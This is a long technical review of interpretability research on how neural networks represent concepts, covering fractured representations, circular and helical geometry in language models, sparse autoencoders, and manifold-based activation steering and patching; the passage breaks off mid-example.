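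The hidden units looked very different. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units produced the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, the units showed irregular, finely detailed patches, and the two sides matched only in the output.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry.

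They call the copy's representation fractured and entangled:

- **Fractured** means that a network computes one concept in several disconnected pieces. The copy draws the two sides of the skull separately, although one computation could serve both.
- **Entangled** means that things that should be independent affect one another. In a copy of a Picbreeder apple, a weight that changed the size of the apple also changed its stem.

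Ideally, a network would have a unified factored representation, in which it computes each concept once and keeps independent concepts separate. The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce the opposite.

The copy might only look disordered because it stores the same orderly features along directions that don't match single units. Plotting its principal components made it look only slightly more organised. Varying the weights along random directions still distorted the copy's skull, while the evolved network's skull stayed symmetrical. These checks make this explanation less likely, though they don't cover every possible change of coordinates. Copies made with ReLU units, which are more standard, were also disorderly.

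The demonstration covers three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple). The comparison favours the evolved networks, since people had selected those networks over many generations and the target pictures were regular because the same networks had produced them. The demonstration proves that identical pictures can come from very different computations, but it doesn't show how often training produces the fractured kind.

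### What makes the evolved networks orderly?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of discovery matters. Symmetry appeared in the skull image's ancestors long before the skull did, so later changes could build on it. Gradient descent instead fitted the network directly to the finished image. Gradients may not be the main problem, because a 2011 experiment ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a Picbreeder image as its fixed goal and produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals.

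Robustness to changed weights may be another factor. Braun and colleagues proved that it favours orderly representations in linear networks. Picbreeder makes new pictures by randomly changing networks, so networks that tolerate such changes have more usable offspring, but nobody has shown that the result for linear networks carries over to Picbreeder.

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can do better under the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network but retrained its weights from random values. With suitable settings, some units became symmetrical. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others. In one case, this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical units. This pruning worked best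 at a particular network depth for each picture.

They scored networks by changing each weight slightly and using a vision–language model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. If it did, the weight passed. Three standard ways of removing weights left networks in which no weight passed, while removing duplicate units always left some that did. However, a weight with no effect on the picture would also pass, so the score measures robustness more directly than organisation.

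Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to encourage order in a network's activations during training. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct those activations, and rewarded the first when its activations were easy to reconstruct. A network trained this way drew nearly the same butterfly as an ordinary network, but its hidden units followed the butterfly's symmetry better.

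The method also sped up grokking in a small transformer learning division modulo 97. With the method and weight decay together, the transformer reached 99% accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. Because the method intervenes on the representation, this result is stronger evidence than a correlation would be. But changing the scale of a network's output can also remove the delay in grokking, so the speed-up doesn't show that fracture caused the delay. The comparison also counts only the transformer's training steps, not the training of the second network.

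Ordinary training doesn't always entangle a representation. In *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026), small recurrent networks had to accumulate evidence over time. A fully trained network kept its variables separate, while a network in which only the input and output layers were trained mixed them.

### From one skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that large models are fractured too, and that this limits their generalisation, creativity and ability to keep learning. Their evidence is mostly inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a sequence but failed at the same task with words. These failures could come from separate mechanisms for the same operation, or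 from one mechanism that sometimes receives bad input.

GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with animals. It may have learned a single procedure for adding, or enough separate ones to cover the question. We can't tell which from its answers alone, just as we can't tell from the finished image of the skull which network drew it.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) looked for this kind of division inside language models by tracking simple facts, such as the capital of a country or the instrument a musician plays, across different tasks during training. A fact learned for one task was often unavailable for another, and the researchers located separate parameters that held the same fact for different tasks. This is more direct evidence of fracture in language models, though not of entanglement. Unlike the fracture in the skull, this one affects what the model can do.

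The convergence hypothesis suggests that training on more data could still unify such pieces. Kumar and colleagues propose testing this by training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and so on. If the hypothesis is right about the effect of many tasks, the network should at some point start computing the two sides of each skull together.

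## Why do some concepts lie on circles and curves?

Language models from different developers all arrange the days of the week in a circle, even though the same task can be done with other geometries. They also place numbers on a helix, and at least one tracks the length of a line of text along a winding curve. A likely cause of the circles is the training text, where the time between two dates mostly determines how often they appear together. Experiments that alter models' internal representations show that models use the information in these shapes, but not always in the way the shapes suggest.

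### Weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They grouped similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of these groups each gave a circle, one with the weekdays in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

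The two coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other. For example, a point at the far right must be at middle height. The coordinates therefore can't be independent concepts.

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and similar questions about months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then edited the activation for the starting day, replacing its position on the circle with another day's and setting the rest to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. These models therefore use the position on the circle to identify the starting day. GPT-2 has the same circles but correctly answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions,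 so having the circles is not enough to answer them reliably.

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours. Pushing it equally far in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours.

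When a sentence put a flight usually on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation stayed near one of the days but moved towards the centre of the circle, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either. In natural web text, the words before a weekday shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters. The weekday circle is therefore better described as seven points arranged in a circle. Concepts with real intermediate values, such as colour, could behave differently.

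### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. They found that the activation for a number a is approximately a matrix C times a short list of functions:

$$h(a) \approx C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]^\top, \qquad T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100,$$

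with one cosine and one sine for each period T. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle with period 10, which tracks the last digit, while the first term separates them along a line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which one can stand above the same spot on different floors.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by giving GPT-J an addition problem and replacing the first number's activation with the helix's point for a different number. This raised the logit of the new correct answer by 7.2. The different number's real activation raised it by 8.3, a fit based on principal components by 6.1, and a polynomial fit by 3.1. Deleting the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as deleting the entire activation. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the helix to add. On three of five other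 tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix, so the model's representations of numbers probably have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

The helix lets a model add numbers by adding their angles, as on a clock. In 27 + 15, for example, 27 is at 252 degrees (seven tenths of a turn) on the circle of period 10, and 15 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is 72 degrees past a full turn. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 42. The helix's other terms distinguish 42 from 32 or 52. At the last token, where the model answers, the activations fit the helix for the sum well. This supports the clock account, but it is more direct evidence of the result than of the steps that produce it.

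*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identified some of the steps Llama 3.1 8B uses to add. In layer 18, addition depends mostly on 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer's total). Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. Each of the 28 neurons has activity that repeats with a period such as 2, 5 or 10, and neurons with the same period together write the sum's position on the circle for that period. Silencing the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability towards neighbouring numbers that were odd when the sum was even, or the reverse.

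Llama uses the same neurons for calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. A circle for the answer month appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. So Llama 3.1 stores the starting month on a circle but does not find the answer by moving around it. This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, because they changed the starting day or month, not the method of adding.

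### Counting the characters in a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, can continue text with a fixed line width and break the lines in the right places, although its input is tokens rather than an image of the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) averaged the model's activations for each character count since the last line break, from 1 to 150, in text wrapped at various widths. The averages form a twisting curve, and six directions hold 95% of their variance. A linear probe still accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count, so a successful linear probe doesn't show that a concept lies along a straight line.

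A curve can fit many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. If 150 counts lay on a straight line, spaced widely enough to be told apart despite noise, the activations for high counts would have to be very long. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps all the activations at a similar length while separating counts that are far apart. Packing the points this tightly makes the curve ripple, so the similarity between two counts falls as the gap between them grows, then partly recovers.

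The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head retrieves information from earlier tokens, scoring each one by a dot product. Certain heads rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which produces a high score when the end of the line is near. Together, several heads with different offsets give the number of characters left. Near the end of the network, this number and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

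Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve with two interventions. In the first, they deleted its six dimensions, which made predictions much worse where a line break came next but had little effect elsewhere. In the second, the text had reached character 42 of a 50-character line, and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the researchers changed only the six dimensions. This is the most complete of the three cases because the researchers also traced how later parts of the model use the curve.

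### Waves in the statistics of text

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circles to how often words occur near each other. The paper starts with word embeddings, which are vectors fitted only to these co-occurrences. The dot product of two words' vectors is approximately the logarithm of how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict, the same quantity that Huh and colleagues derived for contrastive methods. When both words are months, this quantity depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so it is about the same for March and May as for August and October.

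Suppose the value for a pair of days of the week is 1 if they are the same day, 0.5 if they are one day apart, 0.2 if they are two apart and 0 if they are three apart. The week wraps around, so Monday's row in the table of values, from Monday to Sunday, is 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5. Each later day's row is the previous day's row shifted one place to the right, with the last value moved to the front.

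Now multiply this table by a wave, cos(θj), where j is the number of the day and θ = 2πk/7, so that the wave completes k cycles in a week. The two days at distance d from day j contribute their shared value times

$$\cos(\theta(j+d)) + \cos(\theta(j-d)) = 2\cos(\theta d)\cos(\theta j).$$

Every term is a multiple of the original wave, so the result is the same wave multiplied by

$$\lambda_k = 1 + 2(0.5)\cos\theta + 2(0.2)\cos 2\theta.$$

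The wave is therefore an eigenvector of the table, and λ_k is its eigenvalue, or strength. The same holds for sine waves, and for any table whose entries depend only on the interval.

| Cycles per week | Waves | Strength of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant | 2.40 |
| 1 | Cosine and sine | 1.53 |
| 2 | Cosine and sine | 0.42 |
| 3 | Cosine and sine | 0.35 |

In the embedding, a day's coordinates are the heights of these waves on that day, scaled by the square roots of their strengths. The constant wave gives every day the same coordinate, so it disappears when one subtracts the mean. Of the remaining variance, the pair with one cycle per week holds two-thirds. It places day j at

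$$0.66\,\big(\cos(2\pi j/7),\ \sin(2\pi j/7)\big),$$

which puts the seven days evenly around a circle. The faster waves add ripples outside its plane.

The circle depends on co-occurrence falling gradually with distance. If each day had a co-occurrence of 1 with itself and 0 with every other day, all the waves would have strength 1 and no pair would dominate. The days would then form a simplex, like the class means in neural collapse.

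Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. Months form a circle, while years, which don't wrap around, form an open curve. In the word embeddings, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because the many articles about those years break the regular pattern.

They also removed every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, because many other words follow the seasons. "Ski", for example, appears with December more often than with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not. This is causal evidence for word embeddings. For language models, the evidence is only that the shapes match, since they did not retrain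 one on altered text. If the account is right, a model can acquire a circle of months by learning which words occur together, whether or not it uses the circle for arithmetic.

### Distance along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask when distance along such a curve reflects distance between the concepts themselves. They scale the activations to length 1 and assume that, for nearby values of a concept, the cosine similarity is a smooth function g of the squared distance δ² between the values. Since g(0) = 1, the squared distance between two nearby activations u and v is

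$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2g(\delta^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,\delta^2.$$

Each small step along the curve is therefore a fixed multiple of the corresponding step in the concept, so the length of any path along the curve is the same multiple of the corresponding path's length in the concept. A straight line between distant activations cuts across the curve's bends, so its length need not be in that proportion.

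For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distance along the curve correlated with the number of days between dates at 0.97. For years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, distances instead matched a logarithmic scale measured back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose this scale after finding that distances did not match the number of years, so the high correlation is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They didn't intervene on the activations.

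### Shapes learned within a prompt

A model can also arrange its activations into a new shape while reading a prompt, with no change to its weights. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned familiar words to the points of a square grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B the list of words visited on a random walk between neighbouring points. In another version, they arranged the words in a ring and listed random pairs of neighbours. After enough examples, the words' activations took on the shape of the grid or ring, which the words' usual meanings can't explain.

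This resembles Karkada and colleagues' account, because neighbours on the grid occur next to each other in the prompt. But their derivation concerns vectors fitted during training, so it doesn't explain how the geometry arises in a model with fixed weights. The shape may also be of limited use to the model. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) confirmed that the geometry appears but found that models often could not use it flexibly.

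### Directions, curves or neurons?

Researchers disagree about whether to study directions, curves or single neurons in a network. Many chose directions because of superposition, the theory that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. For example, a plane has room for three directions 120 degrees apart. If one of the three concepts is active with strength 1, the readings for the other two are −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero removes the error. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel out, so the scheme works only when few concepts are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed that small artificial networks learn such arrangements.

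Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If concepts don't line up with neurons, researchers need another way to find them. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions dᵢ and weights zᵢ ≥ 0 that minimise

$$\Big\|x-\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \text{a penalty on using many directions},$$

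where x is the activation. The directions, usually called features, are straight, so it isn't obvious that they can represent a curve.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* shows that sparse autoencoders can capture a concept's curve in three ways. A few features can span the space containing the whole curve, or each feature can cover its own short stretch. In the third, intermediate case, which the paper calls dilution, many features overlap along the curve. Five types of sparse autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B all showed dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of a temperature curve with a feature for cold weather at one end and another for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are accurate, but you couldn't tell from either one that temperature is a continuous scale.

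The researchers then grouped features by how one feature's activity depended on another's. This recovered the curves for temperature and colour, and revealed a previously unknown one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, did not separate the known concepts. The researchers consider their own grouping a workaround too, because features that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

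The line-length curve shows how closely the two descriptions can agree. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, with two or three active at a time. Their sum closely reproduced the averages for all 150 counts, with slight kinks.

In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire researcher Cammarata argues that the field gave up on single neurons too soon. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of them now were. Neurons in smaller versions didn't combine unrelated things either, but covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds. Because the experiment changed the architecture and not the available room, it is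 good evidence that a lack of room didn't make InceptionV1's neurons hard to interpret.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model as interpretable. He attributes much of the remaining mixture to neurons that develop new functions from earlier ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" unless one has followed how the neuron changed.

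Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. A label for a neuron's strongest responses may also miss other information it carries, so the audit doesn't rule out superposition. Curves are still needed even when individual neurons are easy to interpret. Each of the 28 neurons Llama uses for addition has a job that can be described on its own, such as responding to every tenth sum, but a number's position on the circle comes from several of them added together.

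## What happens when an activation is pushed off the manifold?

A straight line between two points on a curve mostly runs outside the curve. This causes trouble in practice, because the usual way to steer a language model is to move its activations in a straight line. If h is an activation, the steered activation is

$$h' = h + m\,v,$$

where v is a fixed direction, called the steering vector, and m is the strength. Researchers often take v to be the difference between the average activations for two kinds of prompt. Adding half of v to the first average then gives a point halfway to the second, which may lie off the activation manifold.

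### Halfway from Monday to Thursday

Models represent the days of the week as a circle, a shape they probably learn from how often the days occur together in text. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre. That midpoint is 0.8 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.2 from the furthest, Saturday, so it doesn't clearly stand for any day.

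To see what this could do to the output, suppose the later layers score each day by ten times the dot product of the activation with that day's position, and all other words together have a fixed score of 3. The probabilities are then:

| Activation | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At Monday | 95% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Halfway along the circle | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
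| Halfway along the straight line | 4% | 19% | 19% | 4% | 52% |

Moving towards the centre shrinks the scores of all seven days but doesn't change the other words' score, so the model becomes likely to answer with a word that isn't a day. In this example, Tuesday and Wednesday still score higher than the other days. A real model could do worse, because its curve bends through more than two dimensions and its later layers aren't linear.

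### One curve for activations and one for outputs

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model questions whose answers were days, months, letters or ages, such as which day is four days after Monday. They took the last token's activation at layer 28, near the end of the network, and kept the 64 directions with the most variance. Then they averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a curve through the averages. The curve was closed for days and months, and open for letters and ages.

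They also fitted a behaviour manifold, a curve through the model's ordinary outputs. An output here is the probability of each day, say, plus one entry for all other words. The distance between two outputs p and q is the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}},$$

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with nothing in common. If the model always gave 90% to the right day and 5% to each of its neighbours, Monday's output would be 0.76 from Tuesday's, 0.97 from Wednesday's and 1 from Thursday's. The outputs form a circle because of the small probabilities left over for neighbouring days.

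The researchers then compared distances along the two curves and checked whether straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the behaviour manifold equally well. The last two columns of the table are about steering, described below.

| Answers | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure when steering along the curve | Departure when steering straight |
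|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look, because curves with different shapes can produce them. Distance along a curve is the sum of the steps between neighbouring values. If the steps within each curve are roughly equal, the distance between two letters on either curve is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them, so the two distances will correlate whatever the curves' shapes. The poor results for straight lines are more informative, since they show that the straight-line distance between two ages poorly predicts how far apart they are on the behaviour manifold.

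### Steering along the curve

To steer from Monday to Thursday, the researchers moved through 50 points, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each point they put the activation into 16 prompts and recorded the output. Probability passed from each day to the next in order along the curve, but jumped between values that weren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any of the possible answers. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows the weekday case, where straight-line steering led the model to predict words that aren't days.

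The departure from natural outputs adds up, over the 50 points, the distance

$$-\ln\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

between the steered output p and the nearest output q on the behaviour manifold. Following the curve reduced it by a factor of 2.8 on average.

The absolute difference is modest for days. Averaged over the 50 points, the straight line's distance is 0.019, which corresponds to an overlap (the sum in the formula) of 98% with a natural output. For ages, the overlap is about 76% on the straight line and 90% on the curve. These averages can hide large departures in the middle of the path. The score also doesn't measure jumps, so a path that gave Monday's ordinary output for 25 points and Thursday's for the next 25 would have a departure of zero.

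The comparison is biased towards the curve in two ways. First, the curve passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we should expect it to produce those answers in order. Second, steering along the curve changed each prompt's activation in only 64 directions, whereas straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with an average. Replacing the other directions could have caused some of the damage. A fairer test would apply both paths to the same 64 directions.

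Steering along a surface also worked in a task with two coordinates, a five-by-five version of the word grid that Llama learns from random walks in its prompt. Moving the activation along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed either the row or the column and left the other almost unchanged.

### Starting from the outputs

The researchers then reversed the experiment by choosing a path along the behaviour manifold and searching for activations that would produce the outputs on it. The search started from the straight line and did not use the activation curve. If many different activations gave the same outputs, the search could have ended at any of them.

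The recovered paths ended fairly close to the curve. On a scale where 1 means lying exactly on the curve, they scored an R² of 0.77 for days, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, while straight lines scored 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23. For ages, the recovered paths scored 0.47 and straight lines 0.24, so the curve accounts for less than half of the variation in the recovered paths.

This is better evidence than the forward test, because nothing forces the search to pass through the averages. However, the score counts only the directions in which the curve extends, so a path could leave the curve in other directions without penalty. For months, letters and ages, the researchers also had to discourage unusually long or short activations, because the search could otherwise take shortcuts through very long ones and still produce natural outputs from unnatural activations.

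The result of the same test looks even stronger on the model of a car in a valley, where recovered paths were 0.29 from the curve on average and straight lines were 2.22. But "behaviour" in that experiment was a set of probabilities computed from the activation's distances to points on the curve, not from the predicted picture, so a path that matches those probabilities stays close to the curve almost by definition.

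### Concepts without a known order

All these tasks use small sets with a known order, and the model's answer is a member of the set. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether refusal, flattery or persuasion has a comparable geometry. These behaviours show up over many words rather than in the next token, and they have no obvious list of values to average and put in order.

Even for the days of the week, the curve is partly a guess, because the activations form seven clusters with gaps between them. A point on the curve halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday is an interpolation, though it is closer to natural activations than the middle of the circle is.

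In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to do without the labels and the order. They trained an encoder so that the distance between two encoded activations matched the Hellinger distance between the outputs those activations led to. They then looked for the shortest path, as measured by the encoder. The method still needs a list of the relevant words, such as the seven days of the week, but no label for each prompt.

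On the same four tasks, the method's outputs departed less from the behaviour manifold than those of earlier methods for days (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but more for letters and ages. It replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while the methods it was compared with changed only 64 directions. This imbalance, the reverse of the one in the earlier comparison, makes it hard to attribute the gains to the path alone. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful for steering, not that a true smooth manifold exists in the model.

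### Changing a mean and widening the spread

Straight-line steering can also have a side effect that is easy to miss if one checks only the intended change. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one had roughly the right mean and standard deviation. When the standard deviation was 100 and the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations formed a curve.

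They then steered activations to move the prediction's mean from 300 towards 700. Along the straight line, the prediction was much wider by the time its mean reached 500, while along the curve its standard deviation stayed close to 100.

The task alone doesn't explain why a curve is needed. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of a number y is

$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,y-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,y^2,$$

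plus terms that are the same for every y. With σ fixed, this score changes in proportion to μ. A model whose last activation supplied exactly these scores could change the mean in a straight line without widening anything, so Llama's scores must depart from this ideal somewhere. At the other extreme, an even mixture of the predictions for 300 and 700 would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224.

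The model can also make wide predictions without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its prediction widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Ordinary activations therefore also leave the curve for a standard deviation of 100 when the model has reason to be uncertain. Straight-line steering left that curve, but it may have stayed near the larger region that natural activations occupy. The experiment does show that steering the mean also changed the width of the prediction, which was supposed to stay the same. Sarfati and colleagues tested only lists of numbers, where the mean and width are easy to measure.

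### A formula for losing validity

Strong steering often makes text incoherent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate this damage from the intended effect by using pairs of opposite answers to one prompt, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. If the model gives the two answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, they define

$$\text{preference}=\ln\frac{P_+}{P_-},\qquad \text{utility}=\ln\frac{P_++P_-}{1-P_+-P_-}.$$

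Suppose steering changes the probabilities of two answers from 3% and 1% to 0.9% and 0.1%. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2, but the answers' combined probability falls from 4% to 1%, so utility falls from −3.2 to −4.6.

In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference at first changed in proportion to the steering strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the models' weights instead. This makes sense because, like steering, a weight change adds a vector to the activation, although that vector depends on the input.

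Their explanation rests on two assumptions. They assume that prompts the model handles well nearly always produce activations on or near a low-dimensional manifold. They also assume that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from this manifold, and that stronger steering moves activations further away on average. They call this reliability validity and model it as

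$$D(m)=\Big(1+\frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\Big)^{-p},$$

where m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how far it can go before validity falls, and p sets how steep the fall is. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of all three. The two measures are then

$$\text{preference}=(\alpha m+\beta)\,D(m)+b,\qquad \text{utility}=\beta'\,D(m)+b'.$$

α measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept. Utility has no such term because Xu and colleagues assume that the vector has almost no component along the utility direction.

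With m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = ½, α = 1 and β = b = 0, the formulas give:

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Preference | 0 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.79 | 1.94 |

Increasing the strength from 4 to 8 halves validity and barely raises preference. With p = 1, preference would peak at a strength of 2 and then decline.

The formulas fit the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings and lows of 0.83 for preference and 0.96 for utility. But each curve has eight or nine adjustable parameters, and the fit uses only the steering strength and the outputs, not a measured distance from any manifold. Any other problem that gets steadily worse with strength, such as the added vector outweighing the rest of the activation, could produce the same curves. Another weakness is that the utility measure would fall if the model switched to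 a third review that was just as good.

Xu and colleagues also trained steering vectors to widen the gap between the two answers while keeping both likely. On ten concepts in Gemma, a language model judge gave these vectors a combined score of 1.65 out of 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The best existing method for training such vectors scored 1.56. The training objective does not involve a manifold, so this result supports weighing preference against utility more than it supports the geometric explanation.

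### Experiments that leave the manifold

Researchers also edit activations to find out how a network works. In activation patching, they copy part of an activation from one run into another. If the output changes as predicted, they conclude that this part carries the relevant information. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines whether the network could have produced the patched activations on its own.

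Patched activations are often off the manifold. On the circle of days, Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). Combining Monday's first coordinate with Tuesday's second gives (1, 0.78), which is 1.27 from the centre and matches no day. The paper proves that a set of activations contains all of its own patches only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of the others. Any such combination can be built by starting with an activation that has the right first coordinate, patching in the second from another activation, then the third, and so on. If no patch ever leaves the set, the final combination must be in it too. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition, so a ball or a tilted ellipsoid fails. The theorem guarantees that some patches leave such a manifold, but it doesn't determine how many do or how far they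 go.

The researchers therefore also measured three common methods in Llama-based language models:

- adding a difference between averages
- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions
- swapping directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions hold a chosen variable

Earth mover's distance is the average distance one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into another. For all three methods, this distance was larger between edited and natural activations than between two sets of natural activations.

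### When it does no harm

An edit within the next matrix's null space can move an activation off the manifold without changing that matrix's output. The paper extends this idea to all downstream computation. A vector v belongs to the behavioural null space if adding it to every natural activation leaves the final output unchanged.

Patching can also produce a combination of values that never occurs naturally but doesn't change the output. Suppose one coordinate is always 2 when a second is high and 1 when the second is low, and a later layer uses only the sign of the first. Patching a 1 into an activation whose second coordinate is high produces such a combination, but the first coordinate is still positive, so the output stays the same.

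Whether an edit is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. An edit that leaves the final output unchanged may still alter a layer in between, which could undermine a claim about that layer but not one about the output.

### A unit that natural activations never switch on

A small invented circuit shows how an edit can succeed for the wrong reason. An activation (a, b, c, d) feeds three units:

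- Unit 1 outputs 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5.
- Unit 2 outputs b − 0.5.
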